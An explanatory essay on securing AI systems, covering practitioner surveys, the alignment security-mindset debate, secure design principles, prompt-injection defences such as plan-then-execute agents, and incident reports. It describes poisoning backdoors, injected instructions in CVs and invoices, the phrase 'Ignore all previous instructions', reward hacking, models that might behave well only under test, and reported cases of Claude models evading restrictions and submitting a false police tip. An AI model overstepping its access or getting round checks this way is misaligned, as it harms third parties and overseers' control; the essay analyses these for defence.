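Several problems recur across these studies, even though their samples are biased in different ways. People confused attacks on models with ordinary attacks, trusted a library or cloud provider to protect them, and often couldn't say who was responsible for securing a model. The studies are useful for identifying such problems, but none can show what share of all practitioners know about attacks.

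The studies are also old for a fast-moving field. Even Kakkad's group recruited some of its professionals at a conference in March 2023. Most of the people in these studies built things like sales forecasts and image classifiers, not agents that read email and act on it. Engineers today have probably heard of jailbreaks, if only from the news, but hearing about them doesn't teach engineers how to limit what an agent can access.

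### Courses and contests

Only 30% of the people Boenisch's group surveyed had learned about security and privacy in machine learning at university, while 73% had learned through practice and 67% through self-study. In Mink's interviews, three people had studied the subject in a university course. Two of the courses consisted mainly of reading research papers, and the third covered the subject in two or three lectures. All three could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in detail. None of the interviewees had encountered the subject in an online course, and the researchers knew of no course devoted to it on Coursera or Udemy. Training at work mostly covered passwords and phishing.

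Many computer science students don't have to study even ordinary security. In January 2024 The Register reported on a memo by Jack Cable, an adviser at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Cable had found that 23 of the 24 top US computer science schools didn't require undergraduates to take a security course, the same number as in 2019. In an earlier count, the security company CloudPassage found that only one of the top 36 programmes required such a course, according to Dark Reading's *Top US Undergraduate Computer Science Programs Skip Cybersecurity Classes*. The two counts used different rankings, so comparing them doesn't show whether requirements changed.

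There is less evidence about AI degrees. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) found 73 AI majors in American computer science departments. It also lists the 12 areas of AI in CS2023, a set of computer science curriculum guidelines. The areas range from search to robotics, and none is named after security. Lecturers may still teach attacks under another heading, such as machine learning.

Security courses have often treated AI as a tool. *AI assisted Malware Analysis* (2020) describes a course on using machine learning to study malicious software. In *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025), Feng and Baker-Robinson describe teaching students at Portland State University to use language models for security tasks. These are useful skills, but a person can use a model to find malware without knowing how someone might attack the model. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed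 Attacks* (2026), researchers interviewed staff who monitor companies' networks for intruders. The researchers introduced five risks specific to language models because they couldn't assume that security experts knew them.

It is unclear how much additional security teaching would help. Boenisch's group found no link between awareness and academic degree, but a doctorate in machine learning may include no security training, so this doesn't show that security courses are useless.

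Capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text, are a popular way to teach ordinary security. Kakkad's group built two such tasks about machine learning and gave 15 students 15 minutes for each. Fourteen of the students had competed in such contests before, but only one had learned from them about attacks on machine learning.

In the first task, the students typed sentences to train a program until it was more than 80% confident in each of six categories. Twelve students succeeded. The task shows how training data changes a model but involves no attack. In the second task, the students had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake one kind of cookie for another product, and none of them succeeded. After the tasks, more students rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated. The researchers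 measured the students' opinions, but not whether they could now build a safer system.

*AI Security Literacy* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) proposes teaching security much earlier, in grades 6 to 8. The researchers designed an online platform where American pupils defend an image classifier and then face an attack adapted to their defence. Designers of published defences have repeatedly failed to account for such attacks, and the researchers have no data yet on whether pupils learn to do so.

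Fellowships offer more intensive training. In MATS, for example, newcomers spend several months doing AI safety research with an experienced mentor. Graduates' later careers are weak evidence of what such a programme teaches, because it selects people who were already likely to do well.

### Who is responsible for a model's security

Most of the companies where Boenisch's participants worked had someone looking after the security of the models, but some, both large and small, had no one. When Mink's group asked participants who should protect a model, some named the IT department, and others named the security staff, the web developers or the company's owner. A data scientist at a bank had never worked on a project with the security team and said they lived in "two different sets of worlds".

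Such divisions matter because an attack can pass through several teams' work. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning data that one team collects. A second team trains the model and sees good accuracy, and a third puts it into a product, where a trigger activates the backdoor. The first team could have checked the data's source but may not know what the model is for. The second team does know, but may assume the data is safe because it came from a colleague or client. Several people Mink's group interviewed assumed this without knowing whether anyone had checked.

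During its 2002 security push, Microsoft addressed a similar division by pairing security experts with developers. According to Kumar's group, the company's standard development process grew out of this cooperation, and reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Vista. The new process changed much more than who worked together, so the drop can't be attributed to the pairing alone.

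A few people have carried security methods into machine learning. Andrew Marshall, one of the Microsoft staff behind the 28 interviews, had already helped write the company's threat modelling guidance for AI. The interviewers also proposed extending ATT&CK to cover attacks on models, months before Microsoft and MITRE released their matrix. Nicholas Carlini trained in computer security before working at Google and then Anthropic, and used adaptive attacks against one defence after another. People have also moved from machine learning into government. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models.

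Experts in both security and machine learning can't work alongside every developer. Of the 21 people in Mink's study, only one, a defence contractor, had colleagues who were experts in both fields. He was also the only one who recalled a task that explicitly took attacks on models into account. This may be because of his colleagues, or because he worked on military systems, which have obvious enemies.

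### Knowledge, time and authority

A rival explanation is that practitioners know the risks but lack the time, tools or authority to act. Mink's interviews give this some support. More than half of the participants knew about attacks on machine learning, but only one had built defences, which suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. One engineer said that his projects left "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". The defence contractor estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. An analyst expected banks to reject any defence that made a model less accurate, because the lost accuracy would cost them money. In Kumar's study, all 28 organisations called the security of AI important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

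Experiments with ordinary software also suggest that instructions affect whether programmers write secure code. Boenisch and colleagues cite work by Naiakshina's group in which computer science students made significantly more use of security measures only when the researchers explicitly asked for them. Students who knew good practice didn't always write secure programs.

People who said they knew about attacks often didn't know enough to act. Someone who thinks adversarial examples require breaking into a system will see no reason to ask for time to defend against them. Ignorance among managers and clients can also leave developers short of time. Developers told Mink's group that these people set a project's requirements and probably wouldn't know about such attacks. A manager who has never heard of data poisoning won't set aside a week to check for it. Teaching only developers would therefore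 do little unless they can persuade the people who set their deadlines.

Some of those managers may also have been right to wait, because Grosse's survey found few clear attacks and strong defences cost a lot. A developer who understood this might reasonably have worked on access controls instead.

Many of the people Mink's group interviewed wanted defences built into the libraries and cloud services they already used. This avoids much of the problem, because a safe default, such as PyTorch's limits on model files, protects even people who have never heard of the attack. No library can yet do the same for prompt injection, so whoever designs an email assistant still has to decide what it may read and whom it may write to.

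## The dispute over the security mindset in AI alignment

Courses can teach known attacks, but noticing a new one takes a way of thinking that specialists call the security mindset. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, adopted this mindset early, often without the working practices that go with it. They still disagree about whether it suits their problem, because an AI system in training has no obvious attacker.

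### From ant farms to AI

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) wrote in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (also on his blog as *The Security Mindset*) that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. He recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send off with an address to receive the ants. The friend was surprised that a company would post ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would post live ants to anyone he named. He also described a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and who wondered who else could collect it that way.

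Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a well-known pessimist about advanced AI, applied the security mindset to machines that might become smarter than people. The central example in Arbital's *AI safety mindset* is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that does whatever brings it the most reward. Hutter imagined that programmers would train AIXI by controlling its reward signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition is so exact that nobody could answer Hay by saying they had meant something else.

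In the fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky divided the security mindset into two skills. Programmers with "ordinary paranoia" imagine an attacker reading the file of users' passwords, so they encrypt the file and hide the key. But an attacker who can read the file can probably find the key too. The deeper skill is to stop relying on the file staying secret. The computer stores only a hash of each password, which is very hard to turn back into the password, and checks a login by hashing what the user types.

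Yudkowsky's AI example is a system that might improve itself overnight. He argues that its developers should build it to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, rather than rely on guessing how fast it could improve.

In 2022, a security practitioner writing as elspood published *Security Mindset*, a list of lessons from more than 20 years of attacking and defending software. For each new feature, elspood asked developers to imagine at least three ways to abuse it, such as paying −$100 in the hope of a refund. One organisation had the same flaw in the same web form every year because it kept writing filters against the last attack elspood had reported. It should have changed how the page displayed users' text so that browsers would never run it as code. Elspood could find a way to make about 80% of the kinds of flaw in web applications impossible for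 developers to introduce.

elspood concludes that, since people still can't secure ordinary software, they should expect a powerful misaligned AI to destroy humanity. That is a much bigger claim than the lessons support. elspood admits to having no exact chain of events in mind, only an intuition from years of watching software fail.

### Why a search can resemble an attack

The argument for using the security mindset in alignment has four steps:

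1. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours for those that score well on some measure. A capable trained system may also search for plans that serve its goals.
2. People can't write down everything they care about, so some high-scoring behaviours are harmful.
3. Random tests may never turn up these behaviours, but a strong search can go straight to them because they score well.
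4. Developers should therefore judge a design by the worst behaviour a search could find, just as they would if an attacker were looking.

In his dialogue, Yudkowsky imagines a program whose bad inputs are so rare that random tests would not find one before the end of the universe, although someone who understands the program might. He concludes that the search for such inputs matters more than whether the searcher is hostile.

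AI systems have found such loopholes without any hostility. Schneier on Security's *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) describes a simulated footballer that kicked the ball out of play so that the goalkeeper had to throw it in and leave the goal undefended. A robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to stop bumping into things learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. Scoring well in a way the designers didn't want is called reward hacking. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, treated reward hacking as a kind of accident and attributed it to a badly chosen objective.

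These examples are good evidence that a search can find flaws by itself, but not that researchers should judge every design by its worst case. In his strictest version of that standard, Yudkowsky asks whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, he considers the design wrong, however weak the actual system is.

### Pope's objections

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that training an AI to have good values is unlike computer security because nobody is trying to defeat the training. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt. The training algorithm doesn't adapt to defeat an alignment technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an opponent, but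 argues that such an AI exists only after training has failed, and that the mere possibility of one can't sabotage researchers' work today.

Pope's 99% success rate is less reassuring if many developers use the technique. If 100 developers each used it once and their results were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. The 99% also refers to separate attempts at training. An AI that behaved well in 99% of situations could fail more than 1% of the time, because its own planning might lead it into the situations where it behaves badly.

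Pope partly answers that worry. Extreme pain or hunger could make any person act badly, yet we don't call everyone misaligned, and decent people try to avoid such situations. Pope thinks it is far easier to build an AI that avoids whatever would corrupt its values than one that nothing can corrupt. ChatGPT was easy to jailbreak in 2023, but it didn't steer ordinary conversations towards jailbreaks.

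Pope also argued that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a program. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can train copies of a model on different tasks, then add the weight changes together to get one model that does several of the tasks well. They can double a model's size without redesigning it. Changes to a security system are much more likely to break it. For example, programmers protect stored passwords by adding random text, called a salt, to each one before hashing it. A salt added after hashing is nearly useless.

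This is a strong reason to doubt that one small mistake in training must ruin an AI's values. It is weaker evidence about deliberately chosen changes, because a system can tolerate almost any random disturbance and still fail when something searches for the worst one, as adversarial examples show.

Pope's third objection is that pessimists have a poor record of predicting machine learning. Learning theorists expected very large networks to memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, but the networks worked. Yudkowsky had doubted that neural networks would produce intelligence. He also assumed that generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images by trying to fool a second network, hadn't worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they had, and that it took him less than a day.

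Pope chose these examples, and the learning theorists weren't security specialists, so the examples are stronger evidence against confident pessimism than against the security mindset. People who applied the mindset to machine learning made fairly accurate predictions when there was a real attacker. Carlini and others with security training distrusted new defences for image classifiers, and adaptive attacks usually broke those defences.

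Finally, Pope pointed out that security researchers can usually tell when they have broken something, whereas alignment researchers often can't. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to value signs of human happiness, such as smiles. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but thinks Yudkowsky's objection doesn't refute it, because the objection depends on untested beliefs about what such training would produce.

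### Failures that may not matter

Some critics think the security profession rewards exaggerated warnings. In 2023 a writer called lc noted in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* that nobody notices when a large company doesn't suffer a ransomware attack. If researchers warn of a danger that never materialises, people forget the warning within a few years, but if the danger is real, the researchers get credit for predicting it. They therefore have an incentive to list everything that could go wrong. Security researchers also gain work and money when people think their subject is urgent.

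The title refers to a blunt hacker rule to show a proof of concept (a working attack) or go away. lc imagines a critic warning the developer of a 1980s network program that the language C might let attackers corrupt memory. Without a working attack, the two agree on a fix for an attack that wouldn't have worked. After spending eight weeks building one, the critic understands the flaw better and proposes a more useful protection. lc admits that an expert attacker would still have got around it.

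Some flaws are worth fixing before anyone demonstrates an attack. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* discusses companies that sent emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They probably assumed that replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and received the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this by using an address they controlled, without predicting what would arrive.

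Using a different address takes little effort, but an alignment method might be expensive. One comment under Arbital's article says some approaches to controlling AI might make systems 100 times as expensive to run, so nobody would use them. Researchers who spend their time on unlikely failures may neglect this more immediate problem. The commenter would first look for methods that might work in practice and apply the security mindset later.

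Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, argues against putting off security work. A start-up building drones that buy and sell goods plans to think about security after it has a working prototype. The security expert replies that it can't add security afterwards, because every part that an attacker can reach, directly or indirectly, has to be robust. She estimates that this adds at least two years or 50% to the schedule, whichever is shorter. The dialogue gives no data for this estimate.

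Critics still want better evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for relying on vague theory, parables and analogies. The three have a stake in the dispute, since they were defending their own AI work against people who say it will destroy the world, but their criticism also fairly applies to elspood's conclusion.

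### Worst-case tests without an attacker

A worst-case test can be useful even if nobody is attacking, because it also limits the harm from accidents. Let h(x) be the harm a system does when it receives input x. For any distribution D of inputs,

average of h(x) over D ≤ maximum of h(x)

If developers can show that the worst possible harm is small, the average harm must be small too, even if the inputs after release are very different from those in testing. Low average harm in testing does not guarantee this.

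Engineers already use strict standards in projects without attackers. According to Arbital, NASA wouldn't accept a space probe whose software crashed when seven planets lined up, even if the planets would never line up during the mission. The crash would show that the engineers didn't understand their own program. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that can crash the system as a security flaw. Yudkowsky's first dialogue credits this policy with making the system unusually reliable.

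Current AI models, though, may be unable to pass a worst-case test. Nobody can check every text a language model might receive, and if every model has some input that leads to serious harm, comparing their worst cases doesn't show which model is safer. Training for the worst case can also make ordinary performance worse, as it does for image classifiers. The test is more practical for the software around a model. For example, an engineer can prevent an email assistant from ever deleting a message.

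### Prompt injection and memory corruption

The comparison with security is most precise for language model safeguards. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt injection with memory corruption, in which an attacker uses a bug, such as a buffer overflow, to change the contents of a computer's memory. Both attacks are possible because instructions and data are mixed. A computer keeps them in the same memory, and a language model receives them as one sequence.

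Bugs in how programs handle memory make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Williams-King and colleagues argue that decades of patching have failed to end the contest between attackers and defenders. Programmers can avoid these bugs altogether by using a language such as Rust, which checks how a program uses memory, or by proving that the program is correct. The group concludes that AI developers should likewise stop patching individual jailbreaks and build models in which such attacks can't work. It expects attackers to keep winning until then.

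One of the group's examples, that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" defeated ChatGPT's safeguards for 22 months, is weaker than it sounds. The group cites a website about internet memes and a news article about a planned defence. These sources date the phrase's popularity and OpenAI's response, but they don't measure how often the phrase worked.

The comparison also fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, a stranger's text gains authority it shouldn't have, much as data becomes code in a buffer overflow. In a jailbreak, the user is allowed to give instructions, and the problem is deciding which ones the model should refuse. Rust can enforce exact rules about memory, but nobody has an exact rule for which requests are harmful. Williams-King and colleagues discuss having an AI prove that a planned action is harmless and checking the proof with a simple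 program, but acknowledge that human intentions are hard to express in mathematics. Several of the approaches they recommend come from Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor of the paper.

It is also uncertain whether attackers will keep their advantage in ordinary software. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) expects more danger in the short term but predicts that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers because it will write more secure programs. That prediction applies to flaws that someone can find and fix, and many jailbreaks are not flaws of that kind.

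### Whether a misaligned model is an adversary

Much of the dispute becomes clearer if misuse and misalignment are kept apart:

| Situation | Who or what searches for flaws | How well the comparison with security fits |
|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a model, or a stranger hides instructions in an email | A human attacker | Well, and Pope agrees |
| Training rewards a loophole that nobody intended | The training process, which has no wish to defeat anyone | Partly, because designers still have to look for loopholes |
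| A trained model pursues unwanted aims and hides them | The model | Well, but training has already failed |

Despite their opposing slogans, Yudkowsky and Pope both want to avoid creating a hostile AI. Arbital's article says that the AI shouldn't be an adversary "if everything goes right" and that the first line of defence is an AI that doesn't want to hurt people. It treats locking up a hostile superintelligence as a backup at best. Yudkowsky and Pope disagree mainly about how easily training could produce a hostile AI, and so about how suspicious researchers should be when designing the training.

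Commenters on Arbital's article distinguish the worry that a system will pursue its stated goal too well, as AIXI would, from the worry that a system trained for one goal will secretly pursue another. One commenter finds it reasonable to assume that a strong search will exploit a badly stated goal, but much more speculative to assume that ordinary training may produce a malicious superintelligence. According to a reply, evolution selected humans for having descendants but produced people who want many other things, and an advanced system with the wrong goal might pretend to have the right one.

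Pope rejects the comparison with evolution because evolution shapes genes, which set up the brain's learning process, while people acquire most of their values during their own lives. People in prehistoric and modern environments are therefore more like two separately trained systems than like one system that changed its behaviour after release. This argument weakens evolution as evidence that training will fail, but doesn't show that training will succeed.

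Security experience is most relevant to the possibility that a model is only pretending to be safe. Williams-King's group notes that malicious software often checks whether it is running on an analyst's test machine and behaves harmlessly if it is. A model with hidden aims could do the same, so passing a test would not prove that it was safe. But malware has an author who wants to deceive the analyst, and researchers would first have to show that training had produced a similar aim in a model.

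### Evidence that would help settle the dispute

Researchers could test the two views by training a series of increasingly capable models on the same imperfect objective and counting how often each model exploits the objective's flaws. The results would support Yudkowsky's view if stronger models found more loopholes and kept finding new ones after each repair, and Pope's if stronger models followed their designers' intentions more closely without special defences.

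A single case can't show such a trend. When OpenAI tested its o1-preview model on a hacking exercise in 2024, the program containing the challenge failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the service that managed the test programs and used it to start the challenge. Williams-King's group calls this reward hacking. The incident shows that the model searched beyond the route its testers had planned, but not that it had a hidden aim or wanted to defeat them.

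To look for hidden aims, researchers could compare a model's behaviour when there are signs that it is being tested with its behaviour when there are none. If it repeatedly behaved worse without those signs, and did so to pursue the same unwanted goal, it would be reasonable to treat it as an adversary. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence of safety, because the model might have detected the test in both cases.

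Researchers could also record their predictions before each new generation of models, including which alignment techniques will keep working without major changes. That would be fairer than choosing successes and failures afterwards. lc's rule can help with dangers that researchers can reproduce on a small scale, but a reader who reviewed the post pointed out that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence.

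## Secure design principles that AI systems still lack

Engineers can limit the harm a model can do without first deciding whether it might be an adversary. They can give it few powers and have ordinary software check how it uses them. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out principles for this. Both had worked on Multics, where many people's programs shared one machine. Their glossary includes "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure it can't release the data. People who let an AI agent read their files want much the same protection.

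According to Evtimov and colleagues, Nicolas Papernot showed in 2018 how machine learning violates the secure design principles of 1975. Most models then only classified inputs. The violations matter more now that agents can send messages and spend money.

### Four principles from 1975

Least privilege means giving a program only the powers its job requires. A payroll program has to read salaries but not delete files, and its designer knows this in advance. The designer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know what the next user will ask for, so the easy choice is to give the agent all of the user's rights. An agent asked to summarise one document can then also send, buy and delete things. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked finer permissions for agents as the third most important project in AI security, which suggests that existing permissions are too coarse. Gekker and colleagues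 declare that one contributor's start-up could profit from such a project.

The second principle, complete mediation, requires software to check every access to every object. When an agent sends an email, the mail server checks that the agent's account is allowed to send mail. It doesn't check whether the user wanted this email or the agent was following instructions on a stranger's web page.

A system with safe defaults refuses anything not explicitly allowed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. Filters against prompt injection instead admit any text that doesn't look like an attack, and adaptive attackers have usually got past them. The UK AI Security Institute also used to allow internet access by default in its cyber tests, even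 for a challenge on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs of that challenge, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The last of the four principles is economy of mechanism, which the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* describe as keeping the design "as simple and small as possible". Normal use won't reveal a mistake that allows unwanted access, so somebody has to find it by inspecting the mechanism, which is practical only if the mechanism is small. Nobody can inspect a language model line by line. A designer who relies on the model to refuse bad instructions therefore makes the product's security depend on its most complicated part. A rule outside the model, such as a list of accounts that an agent may pay, takes only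 a few lines of code.

### SQL injection and prompt injection

Databases once had a similar problem with instructions hidden in data, called SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query many databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders by inserting the name they type into an SQL command. A customer can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then add a condition that is always true. The database treats the condition as part of the command and returns everyone's orders.

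Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the customer's text separately. The command is fixed before the blank is filled, so the database treats anything in the blank as data, even if it looks like a command.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned developers not to expect a similar remedy for prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by NCSC technical director David C (2025), describes a model that scores job applicants, one of whom hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. As in the email assistant, instructions and data reach the model in one stream, with no equivalent of the blank. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to give priority to the recruiter, either of which may make an attack harder.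 But the model still has to interpret the markers, and a well-worded CV can mislead it.

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. Engineers can fix an ordinary one, but he doubts that anyone can fully fix a language model. He therefore advises designers to treat every tool the model can use as if an attacker had direct access to it. An organisation that couldn't tolerate the consequences may have to do the job without a language model.

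One recommended rule, which came out of a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading a CV would then have only an applicant's powers, so it couldn't send out interview invitations. But the applicant could still get an undeserved score, because the model has to read the CV to do its job, and limits on permissions can't protect an answer that depends on the attacker's own text.

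Monitoring can help as well. Evtimov's group found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component of a system, and suggested cutting off anyone who submits several bad inputs. David C suggests that companies log what a model does and respond to failed attempts to use its tools, which may come from an attacker still refining an attack.

Attackers already used SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites used SQL. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies will repeat this history with prompt injection by building language models into most of their software before they have designed for the risk. SQL injection is a poor guide to the remedy, however, because web developers had a complete fix available once they decided to use it, and prompt injection has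 no equivalent.

### An agent that plans before it reads

Other researchers have tried to separate instructions from data in the software around the model. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, was one of the first major designs of this kind. In a paper later that year, Luca Beurer-Kellner and 13 colleagues described several such design patterns for agents. They write in the abstract that the patterns, by design, prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

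Two of the best-known patterns are plan-then-execute, in which the agent settles its steps before it reads anything untrusted, and the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and which keeps untrusted text away from the model that has the tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice if it comes to $500 or less. An agent that combines the patterns could work like this:

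1. A language model called the planner receives the request and a list of tools, but not the invoice. It writes a plan: open the invoice, find the amount, and pay the plumber if the amount is $500 or less.
2. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It opens the invoice and labels everything in it as untrusted.
3. A second language model reads the invoice and returns the amount. This model has no tools, so it can't pay or send anything.
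4. Before each use of a tool, the program checks the labels against a fixed policy. The policy might accept an untrusted amount of up to $500, but allow an account number only if it comes from the user's own records.
5. If a check fails, the program stops and asks the user.

Suppose the invoice contains hidden instructions for the agent to send the user's contacts to a stranger. The second model may follow them, but it can't send anything, and the plan has no step for sending contacts. The plan is fixed, like the command in a parameterised query, and the invoice can only supply a value.

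Hidden text can still get the second model to fill in the blank wrongly, for example with $500 when the true amount is $120. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts this as a successful attack. It defines an injection as successful if a model follows it and this makes the agent take an action that isn't in the plan or corrupts a value that the plan uses. Designs such as FIDES, which supplied the idea of the labels in steps 2 and 4, limit the damage to whatever the policy allows. Here the user could lose $380, but not the contents of the account.

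The same paper, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a mathematical definition of security for such agents. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is insecure if an attacker can make it release a secret that the plan never releases. As with differential privacy, the definition compares two worlds to determine how much an attacker can change. An older approach divides a system's information into secret and public and looks for any leak from secret to public, which is too strict for an assistant that has to reveal when its user is free in order to answer a meeting request.

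### The cost in usefulness

An agent that makes its plan before reading any data can't adjust the plan to what it finds. If a user asks it to do the tasks on a shared to-do list, it can't plan the steps because it hasn't seen the list. If it could read the list before planning, anyone able to edit the list could give it orders.

Measurements of how much secure designs reduce an agent's usefulness vary widely. *CapLite* (2026) presents a plan-then-execute design for small language models. Agents using it completed 25.6% of ordinary tasks and 26.1% under attack, so the attacks hardly affected their usefulness. Small models fail many tasks anyway, but *CapLite* attributes part of the loss to the component that provides the protection. Ordinary engineering also makes a large difference. Without another component, the Reporter, the agents completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks.

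*INFUSE* (2026) compared agents with and without two such controls. One, based on Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges, reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. At that rate, an agent that used to finish 60 tasks out of 100 would finish only 15 to 22. The other control, modelled on CaMeL, reduced usefulness less. Neither control reduced the success of attacks by more than chance could explain, although with 200 trials for each combination of model and defence, the study could have missed a small improvement.

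These results provide little evidence about CaMeL itself. The full system replaces the agent's usual way of working with a program that executes a plan and a second model that reads untrusted text. *INFUSE* kept only the idea of a policy fixed in advance, which it used to block certain commands, and it limits its conclusions to its own adaptations. The results do suggest that adding part of a secure design to an existing agent could make the agent less useful without making it much safer.

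Defences outside the model also need adaptive testing. *CapLite* cites an objection that they had not been tested this way, and that policies written by a model are hard to verify. These designs have an advantage over filters because rewording an attack won't change a label that ordinary software attaches to a file. But an attacker can still look for something harmful that the policy permits. If a language model writes the policy, somebody also has to check it, which makes the protection less simple.

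### How widely companies use these designs

Nobody seems to have counted how many working agents use designs like CaMeL, so the evidence comes from individual products. A blog post, *Out-of-Band Prompt Injection Defences* (2026), argues that OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI already applies the same pattern. Codex CLI combines a sandbox (an isolated space that limits what a program can reach) with requests for the user's approval and hooks (small programs that run at set points in the agent's work). ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* summarises a May 2026 post in which Anthropic describes how it isolates its agents, restricts their network connections and screens outside content, with different protections for different products. Anthropic still had several notable security incidents, including prompt injection attacks.

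Sandboxes and network limits apply least privilege well, but they don't by themselves track whose words led to an action. If a sandboxed agent is allowed to post messages, text on a stranger's web page might still cause it to post one. Deployed products seem to have adopted the older part of the idea, limiting what a program can access, more readily than the separation of plans from untrusted text.

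AI systems may lack these principles largely because applying them makes the systems less useful. The security company Sophos reports in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that trials of agents have failed because the agents were too constrained to be useful. Customers want agents that can read their private data, understand outside material and take action, but this combination makes prompt injection dangerous. Sophos acknowledges this drawback of security even though it sells security products. It also describes the threat as still mostly theoretical, since the best-known examples are researchers' demonstrations, although Google found a range of injections on public web pages in April 2026.

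These designs were first proposed in 2023 and have had published guidance since 2025, but they aren't yet routinely expected. They best suit products with a narrow job. A company loses little by writing the possible plans in advance for an agent that pays invoices or an email assistant that only arranges meetings, but it can't do this for an agent it advertises as able to do anything.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

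Excessive permissions can also cause harm without an attacker. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described actions Claude had taken on real websites and servers. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

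The clearest example involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in a form to indicate that it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

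Claude had to read web pages for this work, and perhaps fill in forms, but it didn't need the ability to submit forms on any website it reached. Anthropic could have used copies of the pages, or allowed submissions only on a list of sites whose owners had agreed. Either choice would have made the tasks less realistic, but it would have stopped the false tip even if Claude had behaved the same way.

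The delay arose partly because Anthropic found most of the cases by reading records afterwards. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the company began reviewing transcripts in July. It started with cybersecurity tests, where internet access was supposed to be off, and only later included tests where it had deliberately turned access on. Complete mediation would have required a check before Claude submitted the form. A company that reviews transcripts later can learn whom to notify, but it can't take back what the model has sent.

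Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. That may help, but it depends on the model behaving as trained, whereas least privilege limits the harm whatever the cause, including a hidden instruction on a web page.

Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions. This is a safe default, though Anthropic adopted it only after the incidents. The new tools blocked every case in the report, according to Rijo, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. The report omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how often Claude misused its access.
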